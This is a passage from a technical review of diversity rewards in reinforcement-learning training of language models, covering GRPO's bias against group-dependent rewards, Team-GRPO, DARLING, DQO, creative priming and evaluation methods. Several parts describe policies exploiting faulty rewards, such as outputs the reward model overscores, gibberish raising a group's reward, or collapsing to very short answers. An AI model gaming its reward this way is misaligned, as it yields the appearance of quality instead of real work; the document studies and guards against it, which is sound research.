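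Looking for faults during training did help. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can add to a list one new pattern that the reward model seems to score too highly. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed patterns, and the program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one found. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 60.5 for writing and 3.80 for counselling, both higher than training on the reward model alone reached at any point. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, but the gap was similar with a different judge. The method requires an extra check of every response, and it can find a fault only after the policy has begun to show it.

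These experiments used the reward model's score directly, so a policy could always get more reward by raising it. A gate weakens that incentive because scores far above the threshold bring little or no extra reward, so a gated policy might take longer to go wrong. It could still learn which kinds of bad text pass the gate. Subtracting the penalties from the quality score before applying the gate would make that harder, since a response with a known fault could then lose its diversity reward as well. Baldo and colleagues didn't test this combination, since they used no diversity term.

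## What group-based training does to a diversity term

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's combined reward before it updates the policy, whichever rule the developer uses to combine quality with diversity. For ordinary rewards, this doesn't change the direction of the average update. But when a response's reward also depends on the other responses in its group, the subtraction removes more than half of a typical diversity term, and all of it in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives this result and proposes a correction called Team-GRPO. The paper is a recent preprint, and nobody appears to have published a replication or reply yet, but its main formulas take only a few lines of algebra to derive.

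### Why subtracting the mean is usually harmless

If every sampled response had the same advantage, their pushes on the policy would cancel on average. Suppose the policy answers navy 90% of the time and azure 10%. Navy samples are nine times as common, but each azure sample shifts the policy nine times as far. In general, if π(y) is the probability of response y and c is a constant,

average of c × gradient of ln π(y) = c × gradient of (sum of all π(y)) = 0

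because the probabilities always add up to 1. The same holds if c varies at random, as long as it doesn't depend on the response it applies to.

With ordinary rewards, the mean reward of the other responses in the group meets this condition, because the policy samples them independently. GRPO's mean also includes the response's own reward, but this only makes the advantage smaller:

reward − group mean = (K−1)/K × (reward − mean of the other K−1 rewards)

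RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO, directly uses the expression in the last pair of brackets. Both algorithms reduce noise without changing the direction of the average update.

This also applies to a diversity term that compares a response with a fixed archive or with earlier turns of a conversation. Such a term depends only on the response and on texts that already exist, so subtracting the group's mean does not harm it.

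### A response's effect on its groupmates

A diversity term that compares responses within a group breaks the condition. When one response in a group is azure and the other three are navy, the azure response gets a high diversity reward. It also raises the reward of each navy response, which now differs from one other response in the group. Azure's presence therefore raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from azure's reward.

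Gao and colleagues separate the two effects:

own value of y = average reward of a response y

externality of y = average total reward of the other K−1 responses when y is in the group

For ordinary rewards, the externality is the same for every y and has no effect on training. When rewards depend on the group, the mean of the other rewards averages externality ÷ (K−1), so the average GRPO advantage of y is proportional to

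own value − externality ÷ (K−1)

A developer who wants the highest average reward over the whole group needs a different quantity. Replacing one response changes the group's total reward through that response and through its groupmates, so the correct update uses

own value + externality

The two expressions differ only in the weight on the externality, which Gao and colleagues call α. It should be +1, but in GRPO it is −1/(K−1), which is −1 for groups of two, −1/3 for groups of four and −1/7 for groups of eight. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that can work without a group mean, has an α of 0. As groups grow, GRPO's α approaches that of REINFORCE but never becomes positive.

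The paper's title comes from this negative weight. GRPO gives a response a positive advantage when its reward is above the group's average, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero. A response can therefore increase its advantage by lowering the other responses' rewards.

Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues accept that some developers might want an α of 0, so that each response earns credit only for its own reward, but they see no reason to want a negative one. Most of the methods they examined are judged by properties of a whole set of responses, such as the number of distinct answers, which supports an α of +1. GAPO's developers, whose method penalises common answers, had argued that the standard update is unbiased because the reward formula doesn't contain the policy's parameters. Gao and colleagues reply that the subtracted mean still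 depends on the response.

### How much of a pairwise bonus remains

Many diversity terms average a symmetric distance, meaning that navy is as far from azure as azure is from navy. Let D(y) be the average distance between y and a random response from the policy. The own value of y then includes D(y). Each of its K−1 groupmates also receives 1/(K−1) of its distance from y, so the externality is D(y) as well, apart from a constant. The correct update therefore counts D(y) twice, whereas GRPO counts it

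1 − 1/(K−1) = (K−2)/(K−1)

times. The share that remains is

(K−2) ÷ (2(K−1))

This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It approaches one half as groups grow but never reaches it.

In a group of two responses, the diversity signal is lost. Suppose both have a quality of 0.8 and the reward adds the distance between them. They receive the same reward as each other whether they are identical or completely different, so each reward equals the mean and both advantages are zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the difference between the rewards is still zero.

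Multiplying quality by diversity doesn't help either. For the reward quality × (1 + λ × distance), the first response's advantage is

½ × (q₁ − q₂) × (1 + λ × distance)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two qualities. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.7 and λ is 2. The better response has an advantage of 0.1 if the two are nearly identical and 0.3 if they are completely different. Here the diversity term only strengthens the push towards the better answer, and it does so most when the pair is most varied. Raising λ makes the policy collapse faster.

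If a bonus gives every response the same score for the variety of the whole group, GRPO cancels it when it subtracts the group mean, whatever the group size. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) also points this out. Developers first have to divide such a bonus into separate scores for the individual responses.

Gao and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained to choose one of four lettered options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each answer's reward was its quality plus λ times the share of other answers in the group that differed from it. Because each answer was a single letter, they could read the policy's exact probabilities. The table shows these after 500 training steps.

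| Training | Quality 1 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2, λ = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, K = 4, λ = 1 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, K = 8, λ = 1 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| REINFORCE, K = 4, λ = 1 | 75.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, K = 4, λ = 1 | 53.2% | 28.8% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| GRPO, K = 4, λ = 3 | 53.8% | 28.6% | 13.0% | 4.6% |

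In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact answer, the absolute differences between predicted and measured probabilities summed to at most 0.018. GRPO with groups of two chose the best option every time, even at λ = 5.

The full diversity bonus also lowers quality. Average quality is 0.90 with GRPO at K = 8 but only 0.70 with Team-GRPO, which picks an option worth nothing in 4.5% of its answers. Quality is higher with GRPO because part of the bonus is lost, so a developer who corrects the update may need a smaller λ.

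### When a larger weight is enough

The last row of the table shows the simplest correction. For a symmetric pairwise term, GRPO needs the diversity weight multiplied by

2(K−1) ÷ (K−2)

This is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. With λ tripled, GRPO at K = 4 reached almost the same policy as Team-GRPO. A developer who has tuned λ by experiment at one group size may have made much of this correction without knowing it, but the same λ will have a different effect at another group size.

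In groups of two, none of the diversity term is left, so no multiplier can restore it. A multiplier also can't exactly correct rewards such as quality × distance, because they aren't symmetric. If a good response and a bad one are far apart, the good one gets more reward for the distance between them. This reward has two parts. One is the same for both responses, and the other moves reward from the worse response to the better one without changing the total. GRPO weakens the first part and strengthens the second. Raising λ scales both by the same factor, so it can't restore the right balance between them.

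The remaining error can still be small with larger groups. In exact calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, GRPO with the best λ reached 11% of Team-GRPO's group reward with groups of two, 89% with groups of four and 96% with groups of eight.

Larger groups don't always help, however. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes training with a reward for a whole set of responses. One such reward multiplies correctness by the number of different strategies. GRPO earned 67% of the attainable reward with groups of two but 44% with groups of eight, because the policy settled on one correct strategy.

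### Team-GRPO

Team-GRPO credits each response with the change it makes to the group's reward. If R is the total reward of a set of responses, computed as if that set were the whole group, then

advantage of response k = R(group) − K/(K−1) × R(group without k)

This equals K times the change that response k causes in the average reward. The second term doesn't depend on response k, so subtracting it reduces noise without adding bias.

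For example, a group might have three navy responses and one azure, each with a reward equal to its quality, 1, plus the share of its groupmates that differ from it. The reward is 1.33 for each navy response and 2 for azure, for a total of 6. Without azure, each navy response's reward would be 1, for a total of 3, so azure's advantage under Team-GRPO is 6 − 4/3 × 3 = +2. Without one of the navy responses, the total would be 5, so each navy response's advantage is 6 − 4/3 × 5 = −0.67. These advantages are four times as large as GRPO's, which are +0.5 for azure and −0.17 for each navy response. A factor of 4/3 applies to quality differences too, and the remaining factor of 3 is the multiplier for groups of four.

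The method adds little computation when the reward uses pairwise distances, because the program already has the distance matrix and only has to leave out one row and one column for each response. But if a language model judges the variety of the whole set, each group needs K extra judgements.

When a group has two responses, removing one leaves a single response, which has no diversity score. Gao and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the pair's total reward, based on the other response and the rest of the batch. This reduces the average squared advantage by a factor of 2.6 compared with setting the missing diversity to zero.

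Team-GRPO's updates are noisier than RLOO's. In exact calculations for a random policy, their variance was 5.3 times as high with groups of three, 1.7 times with four and 2.1 times with eight, after adjusting for update size. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not RLOO's systematic error, which was 64% of the correct update's size with groups of four and 39% with eight.

### Leave-one-out credit in SetPO and DQO

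*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind DARLING, had already given each response credit for its effect on the group's diversity. It first computes each response's average similarity m to its groupmates. The group's diversity is the average of −ln(1 + m) over its responses, and a response's credit is the group's diversity with it minus the diversity without it. In the group of three navys and one azure, with a similarity of 1 between equal colours and 0 otherwise, azure's credit is +0.31 and each navy's is −0.11.

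SetPO adds this credit after GRPO has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, so the subtraction can't weaken it. Gao and colleagues treat SetPO as a special case of Team-GRPO, but the match is exact only for the diversity part, because SetPO's quality part still depends on the spread of rewards in each group. SetPO also needs at least three samples, because removing one of two responses would leave the other with nothing to be compared with.

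On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding leave-one-out credit to GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy across six math problem sets from 47.2% to 52.8%. With GSPO, a variant that adjusts probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.1%. These comparisons show the effect of adding a diversity term, but not how much of it comes from the leave-one-out credit, because no run used the same similarity measure with GRPO's group mean instead.

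*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* shows that, when diversity is measured by mean distance, a response's average distance from its groupmates and its leave-one-out credit differ within a group only by a positive factor and an added constant. Standardising either one therefore gives the same numbers. This agrees with the multiplier above, since GRPO gets only the weight of such a term wrong when the group has more than two members.

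DQO also uses leave-one-out credit, based on its determinant. Chen and colleagues adopted it to reduce noise and state that it leaves the average update unbiased. They prove that the credit lies between 0 and ln(1 + K), but for embeddings of length 1 the upper limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, at any group size. A single response therefore can't dominate the update through its diversity alone.

The update that Chen and colleagues give doesn't subtract a group mean. If a developer added DQO's credits to the rewards before GRPO subtracted the mean, the credits would cancel in groups of two, because both responses receive the same amount. The published results for groups of two don't settle whether this happened. On GSM8K, where the researchers used GRPO, the share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.40 with the diversity term and 0.32 without it, which suggests that the credits had some effect.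 On instruction following, where they used PPO, which doesn't subtract a group mean, the share was 0.62 with the term and 0.64 without it.

*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) takes another approach, for models that design biological molecules. It samples several groups under the same conditions and compares their diversity. It then divides each group's diversity reward among its members, giving more to those with a high leave-one-out contribution, which measures how much the group's diversity would fall without them. The drawback is having to sample several groups for each prompt.

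### Matching the spread of human opinions

Gao and colleagues tested Team-GRPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions and the distribution of answers in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The training set had 32,372 question-country pairs, and the test set had 1,154 pairs based on 510 other questions.

The reward for an answer was twice its share among the country's respondents, minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. With t as the respondents' share and π as the policy's, the correct update balances when 2t − 2π is equal for all answers, which happens when π matches t. For a group of K answers, GRPO subtracts (K−2)/(K−1) × π instead of 2π, so it penalizes common answers too weakly.

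Suppose 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of respondents choose the four options. With groups of two, a model trained with GRPO should end up always choosing the most popular option. With groups of four, it should choose the most popular option 72.5% of the time and the second most popular 27.5% of the time. With groups of eight, those figures should be 67.5% and 32.5%. In all three cases, it should never choose the other two options.

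The table shows the squared error on the test set after 200 steps with 256 responses each. The untrained model's error was 0.197. The centred witness, from *Sample What You Say* (2026), doubles the penalty for repeated answers but still subtracts the group's mean. Poly-EPO compares pairs drawn from a larger group, so it can't run with only two samples.

| Training | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
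| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | not run | not run |
| Centred witness | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Poly-EPO | not possible | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

GRPO with groups of two made the model much worse at representing opinion. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same, compared with 17% of items for the untrained model. Larger groups prevented most of the collapse but hardly improved on the untrained model.

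Team-GRPO's advantage is clearest with two samples. With groups of eight, the centred witness, Poly-EPO and Team-GRPO were within 0.005 of one another, so any of the three corrections would suffice.

### Open-ended answers

The other large experiment used 4,000 prompts from real chat logs and a reward similar to DARLING's:

reward = quality × (1 + 2 × mean distance to groupmates)

Gao and colleagues scored quality with a reward model and measured distance using embeddings. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 150 steps with 64 responses per step and no KL penalty, and ran each setting three times. They then sampled ten answers to each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts. Utility in the table is the total quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, with later answers given less weight.

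| Training | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO mostly preserved the untrained model's variety while improving quality. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model trained with groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. GRPO's first answers were better, however, by 0.53 points with groups of two and 0.37 with groups of eight, so a user who reads only one answer would do better with GRPO.

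GRPO had also moved further from the untrained model, which alone could have reduced variety. But when Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints at the same KL divergence, Team-GRPO still gave 1.12 more distinct answers with groups of two and 0.72 more with groups of eight. Its advantage also remained when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged a sample of 100 prompts, which matters because the training reward and the benchmark's quality scorer come from the same family of models.

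The weight of the diversity term made a large difference. When the researchers lowered it from 2 to 0.25, Team-GRPO and GRPO gave nearly the same number of distinct answers with groups of two (3.18 and 3.10). With a weight this small, the best policy for the group is close to the one that maximises quality alone.

### Why DARLING still worked

DARLING subtracts the group's mean, yet it produced 5.49 distinct answers, compared with 2.08 for plain GRPO. This is consistent with the theory because Li and colleagues used groups of eight, which keep 3/7 of a symmetric pairwise term. In exact calculations with rewards like DARLING's, GRPO with groups of eight reached 93% to 96% of Team-GRPO's group reward. The theory predicts that DARLING would fail with groups of two, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

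DARLING's formula also limits the harm from a weakened diversity term. Its reward is quality × diversity, with no separate quality term, so a policy that always gives one answer gets zero reward. For two equally good answers, the distance term is symmetric and makes up the whole reward. Weakening it to 3/7 means the policy moves towards an even split more slowly, but it ends up in the same place. In Gao and colleagues' reward, a repeated answer still gets its full quality score, which can outweigh a weakened diversity term.

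This may explain why their GRPO model lost variety with groups of eight, while DARLING's became slightly more varied than its starting model, but the two experiments also used different models and distance measures. Nobody has trained a model on DARLING's exact reward with both updates, so it isn't known how much the correction would help DARLING.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate problem, and it can lower or raise diversity. When Li and colleagues restored it in DARLING, the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.35. In the four-option test with groups of four, it made GRPO's policy more varied, lowering the best option's share from 88% to 70%.

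### When gibberish raises the group's reward

Counting a response's effect on its groupmates can reward gibberish. Suppose a group contains three identical good answers of quality 0.8 and a fourth response that is completely different. The reward is quality × (1 + 2 × mean distance). The table shows the fourth response's advantage. In the last column, each distance is also multiplied by the groupmate's quality.

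| Fourth response | GRPO | Team-GRPO | Team-GRPO, distance weighted by groupmate's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New good answer, quality 0.8 | +0.80 | +3.20 | +2.56 |
| Gibberish, quality 0.1 | −0.78 | +1.10 | −0.38 |

Under Team-GRPO, the gibberish has a positive advantage because it raises the rewards of the three good answers by making them less repetitive. Each good answer has an advantage of −0.37. The fault lies in the reward, since a policy with only one good answer and unlimited kinds of gibberish would maximise the group's average reward by writing gibberish 34% of the time. Team-GRPO optimises that reward correctly, whereas GRPO discourages the gibberish partly because it raises the other answers' rewards.

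The NoveltyBench experiment showed no sign of this, since Team-GRPO's answers scored higher for quality than the untrained model's. Those prompts usually have many good answers, so the policy could vary its answers without lowering quality much. The risk should be greater for prompts with few good answers.

Even with a quality gate on the diversity reward, good answers still earn a reward for being unlike the gibberish. To prevent this, the program also has to leave responses that fail the gate out of the comparison set, or weight each distance by the quality of both responses, as in the last column. This weighted distance is symmetric, so for groups of more than two a developer could keep ordinary GRPO and use the multiplier. No published work tests either change with Team-GRPO.

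## Judging whether a run gained anything

Training with a diversity reward usually raises the quantity it rewards, so a rise in that quantity doesn't show that users get more good answers.

1. Train a control run without the diversity term and keep everything else the same, including whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.
2. Train several runs with different values of λ, including one large enough to lower quality visibly.
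3. Plot the runs on a chart with diversity on one axis and quality on the other.
4. Measure diversity with an instrument that the reward didn't use.
5. Score quality with a judge that took no part in training.
6. Read the outputs that the diversity measure ranks highest, looking for gibberish, padding and off-topic text.
7. Sample from the control run at several higher temperatures and add these points to the chart. If one of them matches a diverse run on both axes, the diversity reward achieved nothing that a sampling setting couldn't.

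A policy can learn to exploit the faults of whatever scores it, so the evaluation should use different measures from the reward. For its evaluation, *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) used a different embedding model from the one in the reward, and replaced the reward model with a much larger language model as judge. A second embedding model can still share the first one's weaknesses, such as placing gibberish far from everything else, so it helps to add an equivalence classifier or human readers.

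Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which of two models gave more varied responses, and compared its scores with people's on 18 prompts. Both usually favored the model trained with DQO, the determinant method, over the one trained on quality alone. But their scores agreed only loosely from prompt to prompt, with a correlation of 0.41 when calculated from the published figures, although Chen and colleagues describe them as highly correlated. A language model may therefore be able to judge which run is more varied, but not how large the difference is.

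### Counting only acceptable answers

Suppose run A gives ten distinct answers to a prompt, of which three are acceptable. Run B also gives ten answers, all acceptable, but only five are distinct. Run A scores higher on a count of distinct answers, ten to five. But someone looking for usable ideas would get five from run B and only three from run A, and would have to sort through run A's seven bad answers to find them.

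An evaluation has to discard unacceptable outputs before measuring variety, because average quality and the number of distinct answers don't show how many of the distinct answers are good. One run might produce five copies of a good answer and five different bad ones, while another produces five different good answers and five copies of a bad one. Both runs have six distinct answers, and half of their outputs are acceptable, but the first offers one usable answer and the second offers five.

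The result also depends on how many answers the developer samples. If three in every ten answers from run A are acceptable and new, and run B only ever produces five different acceptable answers, run A will have produced more of them after about 17 samples. That would make run A the better choice when a program can easily discard bad answers, for example by running tests on code.

### What pass@k and NoveltyBench's utility miss

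Two common measures combine quality with variety. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k wrong answers ÷ ways to choose any k answers)

For three attempts from run A, this is 1 − 35/120, or 71%.

NoveltyBench's utility models a user who reads answers in order and may stop after any of them:

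utility = sum of wᵢ × qualityᵢ, over answers that differ from all earlier ones

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and each is a fixed fraction p of the one before, where p represents the user's patience. The next table uses p = 0.8, sets quality to 8 for acceptable answers and 2 for unacceptable ones, and averages over random orders.

| Ten answers | Distinct | Distinct and acceptable | pass@3 | Utility |
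|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: ten distinct, three acceptable | 10 | 3 | 71% | 3.8 |
| Run B: five distinct, all acceptable | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.5 |
| One acceptable answer, ten times | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Ten distinct answers, none acceptable | 10 | 0 | 0% | 2.0 |

Run B scores higher than run A on both measures, but pass@3 would give ten copies of one acceptable answer the same score as run B, because it only measures whether at least one sampled answer is acceptable. Utility can overvalue variety, ranking ten different bad answers above a good answer given ten times, because it gives some credit for new answers even when they are bad, but none for repeats. It also depends on the classifier used to tell which answers differ.

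When k is large, pass@k can also be high for a policy that mostly guesses. A policy with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 independent attempts. That success is useful only if something can identify the correct attempt.

For open-ended tasks, Chen and colleagues define pass@10 as the highest reward-model score among ten responses. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a run can raise pass@10 by making the quality of its responses vary more. Taking the maximum also favours responses that the reward model scores too highly.

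### Comparing curves instead of points

The idea of plotting quality against diversity comes from research on decoding, the step in which a program draws tokens from a trained model. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, defined the goal as

quality + λ × entropy

where people judge the quality and λ depends on the task. A translator would want a small λ and a storyteller a large one. The researchers tested four decoding methods at five settings each on GPT-2, and 146 crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations of 48 news openings and similar texts.

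Sampling directly from the model's probabilities gave the highest entropy and the lowest quality. Settings that favoured likely tokens raised quality and lowered entropy. Comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore show little more than which setting favours likely tokens more. At equal entropy, the three standard sampling methods had about the same quality over a wide range. They differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling was best. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

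The same comparison works for training runs. If one method has higher quality than another at every level of diversity, it is better for any λ. If their quality-diversity curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the task needs.

The ratings also show why a model's own probabilities can't replace a judge. Quality rose with a text's probability up to a log-probability of about −58 for 30 tokens, then fell because the most probable texts often repeated themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. A very low probability can still help identify word salad.

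### DQO's sweep of the diversity weight

Chen and colleagues varied the weight of DQO's diversity term on GSM8K and on Dolly, a set of instructions. In the table, variety is the share of distinct four-word sequences among ten responses. The last two columns give the share of GSM8K problems solved on a single attempt and at least once in ten attempts.

| Weight | Dolly: variety | Dolly: average quality | Dolly: best of ten | GSM8K: variety | GSM8K: one attempt | GSM8K: ten attempts |
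|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 | 0.33 | 74.6% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 | 0.54 | 76.7% | 92.7% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.62 | 77.7% | 93.3% |

On GSM8K, variety nearly doubled between the control and a weight of 5, and the share of problems solved in ten attempts rose by 5.4 points. Single-attempt accuracy moved up and down by a point or two with no clear trend, so the extra variety did not visibly reduce it.

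On Dolly, average quality rose slightly up to a weight of 1 and was below the control's at a weight of 2. The decline, which looks like part of a typical trade-off curve, is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives an average quality of 6.41 instead of 5.42 at a weight of 2, and 6.56 instead of 5.92 at a weight of 1, with nearly identical figures for variety and the best of ten. These unexplained differences are larger than any effect of the weight in the sweep. Chen and colleagues also scored quality on Dolly with the reward model they had used in training.

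The comparison with other methods shows that variety of wording can be misleading. A method that gives extra reward to unlikely answers reached a variety of 0.86 on GSM8K, far above any value in this sweep, but it solved only 80.4% of problems in ten attempts, fewer than the control. A method with an entropy term had a variety of only 0.38 but solved 92.6%. Each of the other methods ran at a single setting taken from its own paper, so the comparison doesn't show how their results change with the setting.

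Chen and colleagues plotted curves for DQO and the control. DQO gave better combinations of quality and diversity across the sampling temperatures they tried and across checkpoints from different stages of training. The checkpoints matter because a policy often loses diversity as training goes on, so stopping the control run early is another way to preserve diversity without extra compute.

### Creative Priming

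Albalak and colleagues compared their own method with two rewards that multiply quality by diversity, counting only good answers. They call a response creative if its quality is high and it differs from what the starting model would write. They argue that reinforcement learning has trouble producing such responses because rewarding a novel answer makes it more common, and then it is no longer novel, a problem they call the creative paradox.

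One approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to advise it. This priming model reads the prompt and writes a primer, a short text suggesting how to approach it. For a prompt asking what a time traveller notices first in a new era, one primer suggested choosing an object that shouldn't exist there. The response described an obsidian tablet with glowing strands of metal in its cracks.

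Both models are versions of Qwen3-8B. For each training prompt, the priming model writes eight primers and the response model answers eight times with each. A primer's reward is the product of six scores between 0 and 1:

- the quality of its responses, multiplied by their distance from the starting model's responses (the deviation);
- the differences among its responses;
- their difference from the responses to the other seven primers;
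- a language model's rating of the primer;
- the primer's difference from the others for the same prompt;
- its difference from primers for other prompts.

GRPO then compares the eight primers. All the responses to a primer belong to one GRPO sample, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't weaken the reward for differences among those responses.

The two rival methods were DARLING and DGRPO. DGRPO multiplies a response's mean cosine distance from the other responses in its group by a quality score that levels off at 1. Albalak and colleagues trained every method with and without deviation in the reward.

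They then sampled 64 responses to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts. They kept a response if its cosine distance from each of 64 responses by the starting model was above 0.2 and its quality was above the starting model's average for that prompt. The last column of the table shows the number of distinct answers among the kept responses.

| Method | Quality (0–100) | Distinct answers | Distinct answers that passed |
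|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.5 | 18.1 | none, by definition |
| Untrained priming model | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING with deviation | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming with deviation | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Without deviation in the reward, DGRPO and creative priming gave almost the same number of distinct answers, but creative priming had nearly three times as many that were also good and new. This difference would not have shown up in a count of all distinct answers.

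The size of the advantage depends on the thresholds. The starting model's average quality is about 90, so an answer that scores 88 would usually fail, although many users would accept it. When Albalak and colleagues combined the results over all possible thresholds, the lead of creative priming with deviation over DGRPO shrank from 200% to 52%, while its lead over DARLING grew from 39% to 57%. When they used the Vendi score instead of counting distinct answers, creative priming with deviation led DGRPO by only 10%. The judge's criteria for quality also include surprise, so novelty already raises the quality score to some extent.

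DGRPO's low quality may have a simpler cause than the creative paradox. Its quality score is a sigmoid with its midpoint at −5 on the reward model's scale, so a response that the reward model scores at 0 already gets 0.993 out of a possible 1. Above that level, only diversity can raise the reward noticeably. Creative priming uses the same sigmoid, but its response model is frozen and can't learn to write worse.

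DGRPO's outputs show what it learned. With deviation in the reward, its average response shrank from 261 tokens to 23, and its answer to the time-travel prompt was a single line about neon and advertisements. DARLING's responses grew to 410 tokens, and 86% of them contained lists. Style changes like these can change an embedding a lot without adding an idea. Creative priming's responses averaged 141 tokens, and their use of common function words stayed closest to the starting model's.

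Larger groups didn't fix DGRPO. Going from 8 to 64 responses per prompt lowered quality from 77.3 to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers from 33.4 to 24.5, while the responses moved further from the starting model's. Albalak and colleagues see this as evidence for the creative paradox. The lenient quality score could also explain it, since a larger group may optimise the same faulty reward more effectively.

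Creative priming also probably does not escape the paradox completely. GRPO makes successful primers more likely, just as it does successful answers, so the priming model can lose diversity too. To counteract this, the reward needs its two terms for differences between primers. The loss may be smaller, though, because one primer can lead to many different answers.

The extra stage helps even without a model trained for it. When the DARLING model trained with deviation wrote primers for the original Qwen3-8B, the responses that passed the filter had a Vendi score of 3.22, compared with 2.60 when the DARLING model answered by itself. An untrained priming model reached 1.48, and the trained one reached 4.70.

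The main comparison lacks a run trained on quality alone. Such a run might have produced far fewer distinct answers than the starting model, as plain GRPO did in DARLING's original experiments. DARLING's small increase from 18.1 to 20.5 would then look better. The main results also use a single sampling temperature, so they don't show how much of the variety the starting model could have matched at a higher temperature.

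### When diversity and quality rise together

A diversity reward can improve quality if the policy still rarely gives its best answers. Suppose a policy gives an answer of quality 0.6 in 99% of samples and one of quality 0.9 in the other 1%. A group of eight samples contains the better answer only 8% of the time. If the diversity term raises that answer's share to 5%, it appears in 34% of groups, so the quality score can reinforce it much more often. The policy may end up giving the better answer nearly every time, so diversity can help during training even if little of it remains at the end. DARLING's gains in single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics fit this explanation.

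Creative priming also raised both when Albalak and colleagues used the trained priming model with larger models it had never been paired with. They again sampled 64 responses per prompt.

| Response model | Distinct answers without and with primers | Quality without and with primers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 28.5 | 90.2 → 94.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 → 18.4 | 91.7 → 95.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 → 26.8 | 90.6 → 91.1 |
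| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 → 32.3 | 89.7 → 94.3 |

The test did not include an untrained priming model, so the gains may come partly from giving the model a different text to respond to each time. Prompting alone produced much of the variety. With verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers at once along with their probabilities, Sonnet gave 23.9 distinct answers at a quality of 90.6. After filtering, the primers had 16.8 distinct answers that passed, compared with 10.1 for verbalized sampling, and combining the two methods gave 32.3. Using primers also requires running a second model for every answer.

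Quality and diversity trade off when the policy already gives the best available answer. If a question has only one right answer and the policy gives it with probability 1 − ε, then accuracy falls by ε. If the wrong answers all differ from one another, two samples differ with probability

1 − (1 − ε)²

At an ε of 10%, the policy's answers differ 19% of the time and it is wrong 10% of the time. Gaining this kind of variety always lowers accuracy. The conflict doesn't arise on GSM8K, because each problem has one correct result but several ways to reach it.

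The trade-off is harder to see when the quality score is saturated. Once every response in a group gets nearly full marks, the score no longer distinguishes them, and the update follows the diversity term even if a human reader would see the writing getting worse. The score used in training then stays flat while the independent judge's score falls.

Both effects can occur in one model, depending on how many answers the user reads. On NoveltyBench, Team-GRPO's sets of answers had higher utility than GRPO's, but its first answers were worse.

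### Penalising only lost diversity

The one-sided score in *Steered Not Stirred* suits developers who only want to keep the variety a model already has, because it penalises lost diversity without rewarding added diversity. The paper studies steering a generator towards a higher reward at sampling time. Its score, Q, is 1 for the unsteered model and lower for better results.

The language experiments measured quality by how predictable the text was to a second language model, a score that repetition can improve. Stronger steering with the best single substitute for this measure eventually pushed Q above 1, a worse result than no steering.

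A simple version for training runs would be

score = quality − w × max(0, D₀ − D)

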